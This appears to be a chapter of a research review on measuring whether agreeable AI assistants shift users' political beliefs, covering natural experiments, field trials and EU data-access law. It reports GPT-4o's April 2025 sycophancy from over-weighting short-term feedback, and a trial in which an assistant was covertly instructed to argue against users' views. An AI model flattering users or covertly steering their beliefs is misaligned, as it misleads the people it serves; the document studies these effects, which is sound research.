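Adjusting for confounders fails when researchers can't measure what led people to use an assistant. Natural experiments avoid this problem because users don't decide when a launch, an update or a ban happens. For example, a user's interest in politics can't explain why ChatGPT became more flattering on a particular Thursday. But an election or a scandal may have changed opinions in the same week, so researchers still have to estimate what would have happened without the event.

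### Interrupted time series and difference-in-differences

An interrupted time series compares a population with its own earlier trend. Suppose a monthly poll measures how far people's views on immigration are from the middle of a 0-to-100 scale. The average distance grows by 0.1 points a month and reaches 20.5 in June. In July, the country's main assistant becomes more agreeable. If the old trend had continued, the distance would have been 20.6 in July and 21.1 in December, but the measured distances are 21.0 and 22.0. The distance is 0.4 points above the old trend in July and then grows twice as fast as before, so the estimated effect reaches 0.9 points by December.

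Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method for events with a clearly defined date. Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected their equation in 2020, and in words it is now:

outcome = starting level + (old trend × time) + jump + (change in trend × time since the event)

The last two terms apply only after the event. The method assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued and that nothing else changed the outcome at the same time. A November election would violate the second assumption here. Researchers should say in advance whether they expect a jump, a change in trend or both, because otherwise they can fit whichever shape suits the data. Anthropic's researchers cited the gradual rise in their feedback data as one reason to doubt that a new model alone had caused it.

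Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. Suppose the assistant did not change in a neighboring country, where the average distance grew from 18.0 in June to 19.0 in December:

effect = (22.0 − 20.5) − (19.0 − 18.0) = 0.5 points

The estimate is lower than 0.9 because views hardened in the neighboring country too, perhaps after a war that alarmed people in both. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that views in the two countries would have changed equally without the update. Nobody can test this assumption without observing the first country without the update, which is impossible, but similar trends beforehand make it more plausible.

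The countries don't have to be alike. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021) explain in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* that a difference between the groups causes bias only if the difference or its effect on the outcome changes over time. If one country has an older population, that would cause bias if, for example, older people's views were hardening at a different rate from younger people's. They also warn that matching groups on their past outcomes can create regression to the mean.

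### ChatGPT's release and Reddit's largest political forum

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, as a natural experiment on AI and polarization. They analyzed 6.9 million comments on Reddit's largest political forum. The study period runs from September 2022 through February 2023, with the release in the middle, and the same months a year earlier serve as the comparison group.

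Wang and colleagues scored each comment's slant using phrases that Democrats or Republicans used more often in the 2021 Congressional Record. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "gas prices" as conservative. They sorted commenters into liberal-leaning, neutral and conservative-leaning groups by their average score between June 1 and December 1, 2021, and tested whether the change after November 30 differed in the year ChatGPT launched.

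Relative to the comparison year, liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 in the liberal direction (0.09 standard deviations of all comment scores) and conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 in the conservative direction (0.07 standard deviations). Wang and colleagues describe the effect as enough to move a median author into the most extreme 30% of their camp. This description makes the effect sound larger than it is, because at least half of all comments scored zero and a tiny shift passes many of them.

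To check that the release was responsible, they repeated the analysis with false dates. When they used the November 2022 midterm elections as the event, they found no significant change among less active authors. When they used a date six months before the release, these authors shifted in the opposite direction, toward the middle.

Wang and colleagues trace the divergence to replies written with AI. They used a detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote a comment, and treated low-scoring comments as AI-assisted. AI-assisted replies moved further from their author's usual slant toward that of the post they answered. This made liberals' replies more liberal when they answered other liberals and more moderate when they answered conservatives. The first effect was stronger, so the two camps moved apart overall. Sycophancy would produce this pattern if people pasted a post into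 ChatGPT and published its answer.

### Where the divergence comes from

Rearranging the regression results shows how the same authors' slant changed from one period to the next. Positive numbers indicate a more conservative slant than in fall 2021.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021 to February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
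| September to November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022 to February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

After ChatGPT's release, neither camp moved much. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from the year before, when the camps moved toward each other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the camps diverged only relative to the earlier year's pattern, not in absolute terms. They interpret that pattern as seasonal, which would mean that ChatGPT prevented the usual winter convergence.

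Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. The period used to sort authors covers all of fall 2021. Someone who happened to write about gun violence that fall was classed as liberal-leaning, and probably used fewer liberal phrases from December on. The sorting period does not overlap the ChatGPT year, so subtracting one year from the other would produce an apparent divergence even if ChatGPT had no effect.

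Regression to the mean would also make the effect largest among authors whose averages were extreme or based on few comments, because those averages are more likely to be partly due to chance. The estimated effect was 0.015 for the most extreme third of liberal-leaning authors, against 0.0007 for the most centrist third, and it was about four times as large among less active authors as among active ones. If the false-date test moved both years' windows back by six months, the sorting period would have overlapped with the months after the false date, and regression to the mean would have produced the reversal found in the test. Sorting authors by comments from before September 2021 would show how much of the divergence remains.

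Wang and colleagues attribute the larger effect among less active authors to heavier use of ChatGPT, because those authors' comments became about three words longer and looked more machine-written. But these changes are also relative to the comparison year. In the ChatGPT year itself, comment length hardly changed, and the detector rated the comments as slightly more human after the release than before.

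The detector is unreliable in any case. It gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of being human, although three of the four periods came before ChatGPT. The slant score explains at most 0.1% of the variation in any of seven other automatic measures of political slant. A reply that repeats "illegal immigration" to dispute the term also scores as conservative, so some of the echoing may be shared vocabulary.

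The fall in hostility is more credible, because Wang and colleagues did not sort authors by hostility and the fall occurred in the ChatGPT year. It was small, at 0.03 to 0.04 SD, and the fall in toxicity was even smaller and only marginally significant. Hostility also fell in comments that the detector classified as human-written, and it fell most among active authors, who showed the least sign of using AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments made the forum more civil. Hostility may also have fallen because the midterm elections had ended, and the comparison year had no equivalent election.

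Even a robust divergence in text would not show that beliefs had diverged. Someone who posts ChatGPT's reply under his own name may not have changed his mind, or even have read the reply closely. Wang and colleagues make the same point and limit their conclusion to what people express on the platform. Such replies could still matter as ambient exposure for other people on the forum, but measuring that effect would require surveying those readers.

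*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that after a petition website added an AI writing tool, the petitions' language changed but their success did not. The launch was hard to date because the website had tested the tool on users for about six months before the full launch. The researchers didn't know how the test version differed, so they used the start of testing as the launch date.

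### Five days of flattery in April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic looks like an ideal natural experiment except that it was brief. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the new version for at most five days, and at full strength for about half that time.

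In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later added that the automatic tests had looked good, but that none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

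No existing poll could plausibly detect the result. Someone with 1,000 conversations a year has about 14 in five days. At the rate found in the WildChat conversations, only about 4% of such people would have stated a political position to the flattering version. Suppose that 30% of a country's adults used ChatGPT this heavily, which is generous, and that everyone who stated a position became 0.1 SD more certain of it. Average certainty in the country would rise by about 0.001 SD. Detecting that rise would take two polls of roughly 19 million people each.

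A much stronger effect would also have escaped notice. If all of the 30% had become 0.1 SD surer of their political views, whatever they had talked about, detecting the change would still have required two polls, each with about 26,000 people, or five times as many as Pew's survey. One would have had to run just before the update and the other just after, with no political news in between. OpenAI's public explanation may also have taught users to distrust flattery, which would have hidden some of the effect in any later poll.

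OpenAI had a better opportunity to measure belief shifts before the release, when it ran a small A/B test, a comparison in which a company normally gives different versions to randomly chosen users. OpenAI recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If it had also asked both groups what they believed and how sure they were, and enough people had taken part, the test would have been better evidence than any national poll.

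### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A larger and more lasting change came on August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues found much less harmful behavior in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, so the switch probably reduced how much agreement many users received. But it happened to everyone at once, leaving no unaffected ChatGPT users for comparison, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides agreeableness.

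Some users could also undo the change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, but paying customers protested and it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. People who returned to GPT-4o chose their exposure, so comparing them with people who stayed on GPT-5 would reintroduce the usual confounding.

Two studies used the August switch, but neither measured political beliefs. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) ran an interrupted time series analysis of 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They measured the forum's daily emotional tone and its topics. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) covered only 150 social media posts from the first 48 hours after the switch. Its author considered a study of several weeks infeasible because OpenAI kept making undocumented changes to GPT-5,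 so later reactions might concern a different model.

The final withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, affected too few people for any effect to show in a poll. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). Researchers could have recruited those users and followed them individually, but findings from people who sought out an old model for its warmth would generalize poorly to everyone else.

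Withdrawals have another weakness as tests of belief drift. If a woman's views on immigration hardened during her 451 days with GPT-4o, they may not soften when the model is withdrawn. Researchers should therefore look for a slower trend after a withdrawal rather than a sudden reversal, and a change in trend takes much longer to detect.

### Italy's ban in 2023

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT allows a comparison between countries, which the GPT-4o episodes do not. On March 31, 2023, the Italian authorities banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare software developers' work on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy with that in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. No published study appears to have used the ban to measure beliefs.

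The ban did not fully remove exposure. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimated that, in the first working week, the share of Italian searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, was 20.6 percentage points higher than it would have been without the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell sharply but only briefly, which is consistent with users getting around the ban.

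A small effect on beliefs would have been impossible to find. Suppose 10% of Italians used ChatGPT, half of them got around the ban, and four weeks of use shifts a person by 0.017 SD, half the benchmark from the eight-week trial. The ban would then have changed the national average by less than 0.001 SD. Difference-in-differences needs four polls, two in each country, and each would have had to include about 65 million people, which is more than Italy's population of about 59 million.

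### The most informative future event

A staggered rollout of a less agreeable model would be far more useful than any of these events. Suppose a company switches a randomly chosen quarter of a country's regions to the new model in January and another quarter every two months after that. If certainty falls in each group of regions soon after its switch, a national election can't easily explain the pattern, because it would affect all the regions at once. Randomizing the order also makes the assumption of parallel trends much more plausible. Switching whole regions would capture some of the influence that users have on non-users.

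The two models should differ in agreeableness and as little else as possible. Researchers would need to audit both through the app beforehand, since a new model that was also more accurate or less pleasant could change beliefs for those reasons. During the rollout, the company would have to log which version and standing instructions each user had on each date, and either avoid other updates or release them to all users at once.

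Researchers have to record people's beliefs before the first region switches to the new model. Interviewing people twice before then could avoid the regression to the mean that may explain the Reddit result. Researchers should also publish in advance their main outcome, when they expect the effect to appear, and the order in which regions will switch. People who dislike the new model may move to a competitor, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest, so the analysis should keep everyone in their region's original group. The opt-in testing phase that OpenAI proposed after the April episode would not be a substitute, because volunteers choose their own exposure.

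If the full effect of an assistant's excess agreement were 0.034 SD and the new model removed half of it, such a study would need to interview about 58,000 people twice, four times as many as it would need to detect the full effect. It would need even more if people in the same region tend to change their views together. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find that many participants, but outside researchers could not arrange the rollout without its help.

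## Randomized field trials lasting weeks

Researchers outside the AI companies can still randomize people's exposure by building their own assistant and persuading people to use it. Velez and colleagues did this in summer 2026, in the trial that produced the 0.034 SD benchmark.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled and 3,160 entered the main trial. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user selected Claude Sonnet 5. It could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and new users could import a summary of their preferences from the assistant they already had. For about four weeks everyone used it and earned small payments for weekly tasks such as planning a trip. This gave people time to get used to the assistant, and their average trust in it rose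 from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

Velez and colleagues then randomly divided the participants into three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. When a conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, the assistant could add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

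The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the group with the hidden instruction had encountered a mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered a mention. People the assistant was steering toward basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and people it was steering away had 1.8. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

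By the end of the trial, the covert arguments had moved people 0.034 SD toward the assistant's side, compared with everyone who used the unmodified version. The standard error was 0.018, and the 95% interval ran from just below zero to 0.069. The preregistered one-sided test was significant (p = 0.025), but the p-value from a two-sided test would be right at the usual threshold. The single open argument moved people 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open one by 21.

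### How small an effect the trial could find

Velez and colleagues had a small standard error because they used earlier data on each participant, including up to six answers about basic income from before the treatment. Without those data, the trial could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.11 SD or more. The gain in precision implies a correlation of about 0.89 between people's final answers and the answers predicted from their earlier data. With only one earlier interview and a test-retest correlation of 0.8, the standard error would have been about 0.024 instead of 0.018.

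The minimum detectable effect was still about 0.05 SD, larger than the effect the trial found. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical trial would have about a 60% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test and slightly less than 50% with a two-sided test. For an 80% chance with the two-sided test, about 5,600 people would need to complete the trial. The trial is better at ruling out large effects, since anything much above 0.07 SD is hard to reconcile with its data.

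The researchers also asked one question about basic income every week. The seven estimates of the effect ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD. None was significant, and there was no clear upward trend. This is only weak evidence that the effect was not building up, because most of the group had not encountered a mention by the fifth week and each weekly survey could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more.

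The trial also could not have detected a proportional dose-response relationship. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The third of people with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 0.04.

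### Why one open argument did more

The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of 0.068 SD on the people it reached, a fifth of the effect of the open argument. The covert arguments were also shorter. The sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

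Timing probably matters too. People answered the questions right after the open argument, but possibly days or weeks after a covert one. A pilot by the same researchers suggests how fast such effects fade. In July, they told the assistant to argue to one randomly chosen group that social media benefits mental health, and to give the other group a balanced account. They also paid people to discuss the subject. The two groups' views differed by 0.17 SD while the instructions were active, 0.10 SD three weeks later, and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks, when the difference was no longer statistically significant.

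If the open argument about basic income faded at that rate, its effect would be only about 0.06 SD after nine weeks. A second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, would have tested this, but Velez and colleagues canceled it because the covert effect was so small.

The pilot's effect roughly halved every four weeks, which bears on whether effects build up over many conversations. If a person has one persuasive conversation a week, and each adds the same amount and fades at that rate, the total would level off at about six times the effect of a single conversation. It would reach three quarters of that level in eight weeks, so a year of conversations would do little more than a few months of them. However, the researchers had not preregistered the pilot, and beliefs that friends or newspapers also reinforce may fade more slowly.

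### What covert disagreement implies for agreement

The trial can't show what ordinary sycophancy does, because every group used an ordinary assistant. Any tendency the assistant had to agree with people on other subjects was the same in all the groups, so it canceled out when the groups were compared.

A small effect of disagreement doesn't imply a small effect of agreement. People whose assistant had the hidden instruction rated it as more biased (by 0.12 SD) and as trying harder to persuade them (0.13 SD) than people with the unmodified assistant did, and they were less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD). Agreement is less likely to arouse suspicion, since Rathje and colleagues' participants regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. But an assistant that repeats a user's view also gives the user less reason to change it.

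The rarity of relevant conversations is easier to generalize. Participants with the hidden instruction had about 65 conversations each. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%. At that rate, an assistant that agreed with every statement about immigration would have reached at most a fifth of these participants in eight weeks. An experiment that requires everyone to discuss immigration therefore measures the effect of a conversation that most people would not otherwise have had in that time.

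Unlike the hidden instruction, sycophancy can affect any subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues. At that rate, 65 conversations would include almost four political ones, scattered over many issues, so a survey about a single issue would miss most of them.

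### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Over three weeks, participants with an AI had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each about personal matters. The topics involved questionable choices, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most harm there.

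The neutral version took an extra step because language models tend toward sycophancy. The researchers had the model write a reply without any instruction about taking sides, then used a second request to remove any remaining validating language.

The trial mainly measured people's relationships with others. On average, users of both versions still preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one (0.19 SD). Users of the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points versus 5.70, or 0.20 SD). They didn't spend less time with others, and their intellectual humility was no different.

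The trial's closest measure of belief drift was how certain people were of their own perspective, which they rated after each conversation. People who used the sycophantic version of the assistant were more certain than those who used the challenging version, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. Certainty also did not rise over the three weeks. The difference between the sycophantic and challenging versions may therefore have arisen because the challenging version lowered certainty, rather than because the sycophantic version raised it.

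However, each group had only about 340 people. Without adjustment for earlier answers, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 SD or more, six times the benchmark. The assistant also kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the trial couldn't test whether sycophancy grows as an assistant gathers information about its user. Trials of personalized assistants are often even shorter. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked for advice once a day for five days, and some used a model with access to their earlier conversations.

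### Trials that changed social media feeds

Social media researchers have more experience with small political effects. They also have an advantage because a feed shows political posts whether or not the user asks for them.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day trial in which a browser extension reordered posts on X as people browsed, without the company's help. The first three days served as a baseline. In one experiment, the extension pushed down posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, cutting people's exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added more of these posts.

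People shown less of the hostile content rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and people shown more of it rated the party 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to at least three years' growth in affective polarization. But the 95% intervals were wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 points and from 0.17 to 4.79. Based on a pilot with 70 people, the researchers had planned for a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 and 2.5 points. The intervals imply that the effects would have had to be about 2.8 and 3.3 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting them. Significant results from a trial this imprecise tend to exaggerate the true effect, although two effects of similar size in opposite directions are more convincing than one. The final survey came a day after the trial, so it doesn't show how long the effects lasted.

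In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-week trial in 2023 using a setting that X already offered. They randomly assigned people to the algorithmic feed, which chooses posts for each user, or the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order. A total of 4,965 people finished the trial.

Among about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made political attitudes 0.12 SD more conservative. Among about 3,760 who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was off. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed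 in ways the researchers didn't measure. The researchers had not calculated in advance how many people they needed, and the sample of algorithm users was large enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.06 SD or more.

A larger trial did detect an effect smaller than the benchmark. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,386 people who used a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Five alternative algorithms promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. Together they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD (p < 0.05). But survey responses fell from 16,823 at baseline to 5,700 in the second survey and 3,739 in the third.

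The table compares the trials. The smallest detectable effects are those that a two-sided test would have an 80% chance of detecting. The conversion to SD units for the reordering trial assumes that ratings of the other party have an SD of 25 points.

| Trial | Treatment | People analyzed | Smallest detectable effect | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | 2,566 | 0.05 SD | 19% |
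| Ibrahim and colleagues, any two groups | 3 weeks | About 680 | 0.21 SD | 16% with AI, 10% without |
| Piccardi and colleagues, less hostility | 7 days | 727 | 0.11 SD | 24% overall |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostility | 7 days | 529 | 0.13 SD | 24% overall |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 7 weeks | About 1,200 | 0.12 SD | 22% overall |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 7 weeks | About 3,760 | 0.06 SD | 22% overall |
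| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | 9,386 | Under 0.04 SD | 78% by the third survey |

Thanks to its earlier surveys, the basic income trial was more precise than the larger comparison in which X's algorithm was switched off.

### A trial of everyday agreement

No published trial appears to have compared how an ordinary assistant and a less agreeable one affect political beliefs over weeks of use. Such a trial would need three groups: one using an ordinary assistant, one using the same assistant made less agreeable, and one using no assistant. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of agreement, and comparing the first and third would show the total effect of using an ordinary assistant, including the information it provides. These effects could go in opposite directions, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary assistant brought opposing camps closer together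 despite its sycophancy.

The less agreeable version would have to differ in content as well as tone. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language, but one-sided facts affected attitudes more in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. The researchers should therefore check how often each version presents evidence against the user's view without being asked, and whether both are equally accurate.

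*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for the group without an assistant. The researchers recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. One group gave up AI for two weeks. The control group gave it up for one day, which made the two groups' experience more alike and was meant to prevent unequal dropout. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD, and participants spent time with more people in person. A group without an assistant would therefore also have more conversations with friends, who may be just as agreeable. That is appropriate for estimating an assistant's total effect, because the assistant replaces some conversations with friends.

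#### Issues and outcomes

The trial should ask about perhaps 20 issues, since nobody can predict which ones people will bring up. It should measure both people's positions on each issue and how certain they are. Two interviews before the trial would establish which side each person is on, so that movement away from the middle counts as positive for people on either side. Random assignment makes regression to the mean equal across the groups, so it cancels out of the comparison.

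Ordinary use would provide too little exposure. In WildChat, users stated a political position about once in 370 conversations, so fewer than one person in five would state one in 65 conversations. The researchers could instead randomly pick four of the 20 issues for each person and invite them to discuss each one twice with their assistant. People without an assistant would answer questions on the same issues. Leaving some people uninvited would let the researchers measure how often such conversations happen naturally, which they would need to estimate the effect on a population.

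Random invitations would also let researchers compare issues within each person. If views harden on the four invited issues but not on the other 16, something about the conversations probably caused it. If they harden on all 20, the agreement may have spread to other subjects, as Timoneda found with Grok's accommodation.

#### Sample size and dropout

The next table shows how many people would have to finish the trial in the two assistant groups combined, assuming a test-retest correlation of 0.8 and two interviews beforehand. It also assumes that a person's unexplained changes on different issues correlate at only 0.1, which nobody seems to have measured. A higher correlation would reduce the advantage of averaging across issues.

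| Difference between the assistants | One issue | Average of four issues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 0.034 SD | 7,800 | 2,500 |
| 0.017 SD | 31,300 | 10,200 |

To detect a difference of 0.034 SD using four issues, a trial with three equal groups would need about 3,800 people to finish. Dropout would probably be around 20 to 25%. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for four weeks, and Velez and colleagues kept 81% for eight. With 25% dropout, the trial would have to start with about 5,100 people. Some participants would also ignore their assignment, for example by going back to ChatGPT when the less agreeable assistant annoyed them. In the seven-week trial on X, about 85% of participants reported sticking to their assigned feed. Similar compliance here would shrink the measured difference by 15%, and the trial would then need to start with about 7,000 people.

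If recruitment by email went as it did for the basic income trial, finding 7,000 people would take about 11 million invitations. A survey company's panel would be more efficient. Gauthier and colleagues contacted 13,265 panel members to get 6,043 completed first surveys, but they asked people only to change a setting on a platform they already used. The group without an assistant would be the most expensive. Paying 2,300 people $40 a week to abstain for eight weeks would cost about $740,000.

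Dropout is a greater threat when it differs between groups. In the follow-up survey by Zhao and colleagues, 76% of people who had given up AI for two weeks responded, compared with 66% of the controls. If the same thing happened in a trial of beliefs, and the extra dropouts among the controls had hardened their views by 0.25 SD more than those who stayed, the comparison would be wrong by about 0.035 SD, as much as the benchmark. To limit this bias, researchers should pay everyone for the final survey, even those who broke the rules, and analyze everyone in their original group. Velez and colleagues paid $10 for their final survey and had nearly identical response rates in all three groups.

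People might also stop using the less agreeable assistant because they miss the agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Paying people to complete a minimum number of conversations would help keep them in the trial but would also make their use less natural.

Finally, the trial should include people who are new to assistants. Making existing users' assistants less agreeable might not reverse changes that have already happened, just as switching off X's algorithm had no significant effect on people who were used to it.

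## What data researchers can obtain from AI companies

Researchers who run their own assistant have both the conversations and the survey answers. For the products most people use, different organizations hold them. For example, OpenAI has a record of what a woman in Dublin discussed with ChatGPT in March and which model replied, while a pollster may know what she thought about immigration before and after. Almost nobody can link the two kinds of data for the same person.

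Attributing a change in beliefs to an assistant takes at least the following data.

| Data | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Conversations, with dates | The company; users can download their own |
| Model version and standing instructions on each date | The company |
| What the assistant's memory contained about the user | The company; users can see some of it |
| Results of tests that gave users different versions | The company |
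| Positions and certainty, before and after | Survey researchers |
| Interest in politics and other confounders | Survey researchers; social media companies for people's feeds |
| Beliefs of people who don't use assistants | Survey researchers |

Survey researchers can collect most of the data in the last three rows themselves. For the first four rows, they depend on the company, its users, or a law that requires the company to share the data.

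### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The strongest such law is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The law firm Slaughter and May notes that no generative AI service had come under these rules before. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*).

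The designation is based on 159.1 million monthly users, a figure that counts only people who used ChatGPT's search function. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's published EU figures exclude all other uses, according to PYMNTS. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that the figure was 120.4 million half a year earlier.

### How vetted access works

Article 40 of the DSA lets "vetted researchers" request data that a designated company doesn't publish. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must help identify or explain a systemic risk in the EU, or assess what the company is doing about one. These risks include negative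 effects on civic discourse, elections and public health. Studies of polarization or belief in vaccine myths should therefore qualify, but a study of the belief that AI is conscious might not.

The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to approve a researcher's application for data. For ChatGPT, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which normally has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the form of access and the deadline.

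In principle, researchers can obtain a wide range of data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples including individual histories of what users saw, A/B test results, and changelogs, which record changes to a system. A changelog would let researchers running a cohort study match each conversation to a model version. A/B tests are randomized, so they avoid the confounding that affects cohort studies.

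A company has 15 days to ask for changes to a request. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) says it can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The European Commission says commercial considerations may change how a company provides access but don't automatically justify refusing it. If the regulator rejects the objection, the company can propose mediation at its own expense. An objection followed by mediation could add about four months to the 80 working days.

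Article 40 gives researchers access only to data that a company already has, which is a major limitation for research on beliefs. OpenAI, for example, probably has no record of how certain its users are about immigration. Researchers can't use the procedure to make OpenAI survey its users or release a less agreeable model region by region. If OpenAI has deleted last year's conversations, it can truthfully answer that it no longer has them.

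Researchers must also apply separately to each company, and again for each new project or added team member. They may not show the data to reviewers, so outsiders can check the analysis code but not rerun it on the real records. Researchers also lose track of anyone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude, unless Anthropic cooperates or the person donates their later conversations.

### Whether access reaches private conversations

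Nobody has settled whether researchers can request ordinary chats or only those in which ChatGPT searched the web. For example, Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for.

The second conversation matters more for research on sycophancy. ChatGPT often decides when to search, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches for 46% of queries. Those queries are unlikely to be a random sample, because someone who wants a fact gives ChatGPT more reason to search than someone who wants support for an opinion. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, opposing camps converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, so a study limited to searches could overstate how much ChatGPT moderates opinions.

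There is a reasonable case for wider access. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says the designation lets it investigate "any related system". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that chat could count as a related system. OpenAI would then have to assess chat's risks, and researchers could request data to study them. Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers from what it learned in training, because it still meets the user's need for information.

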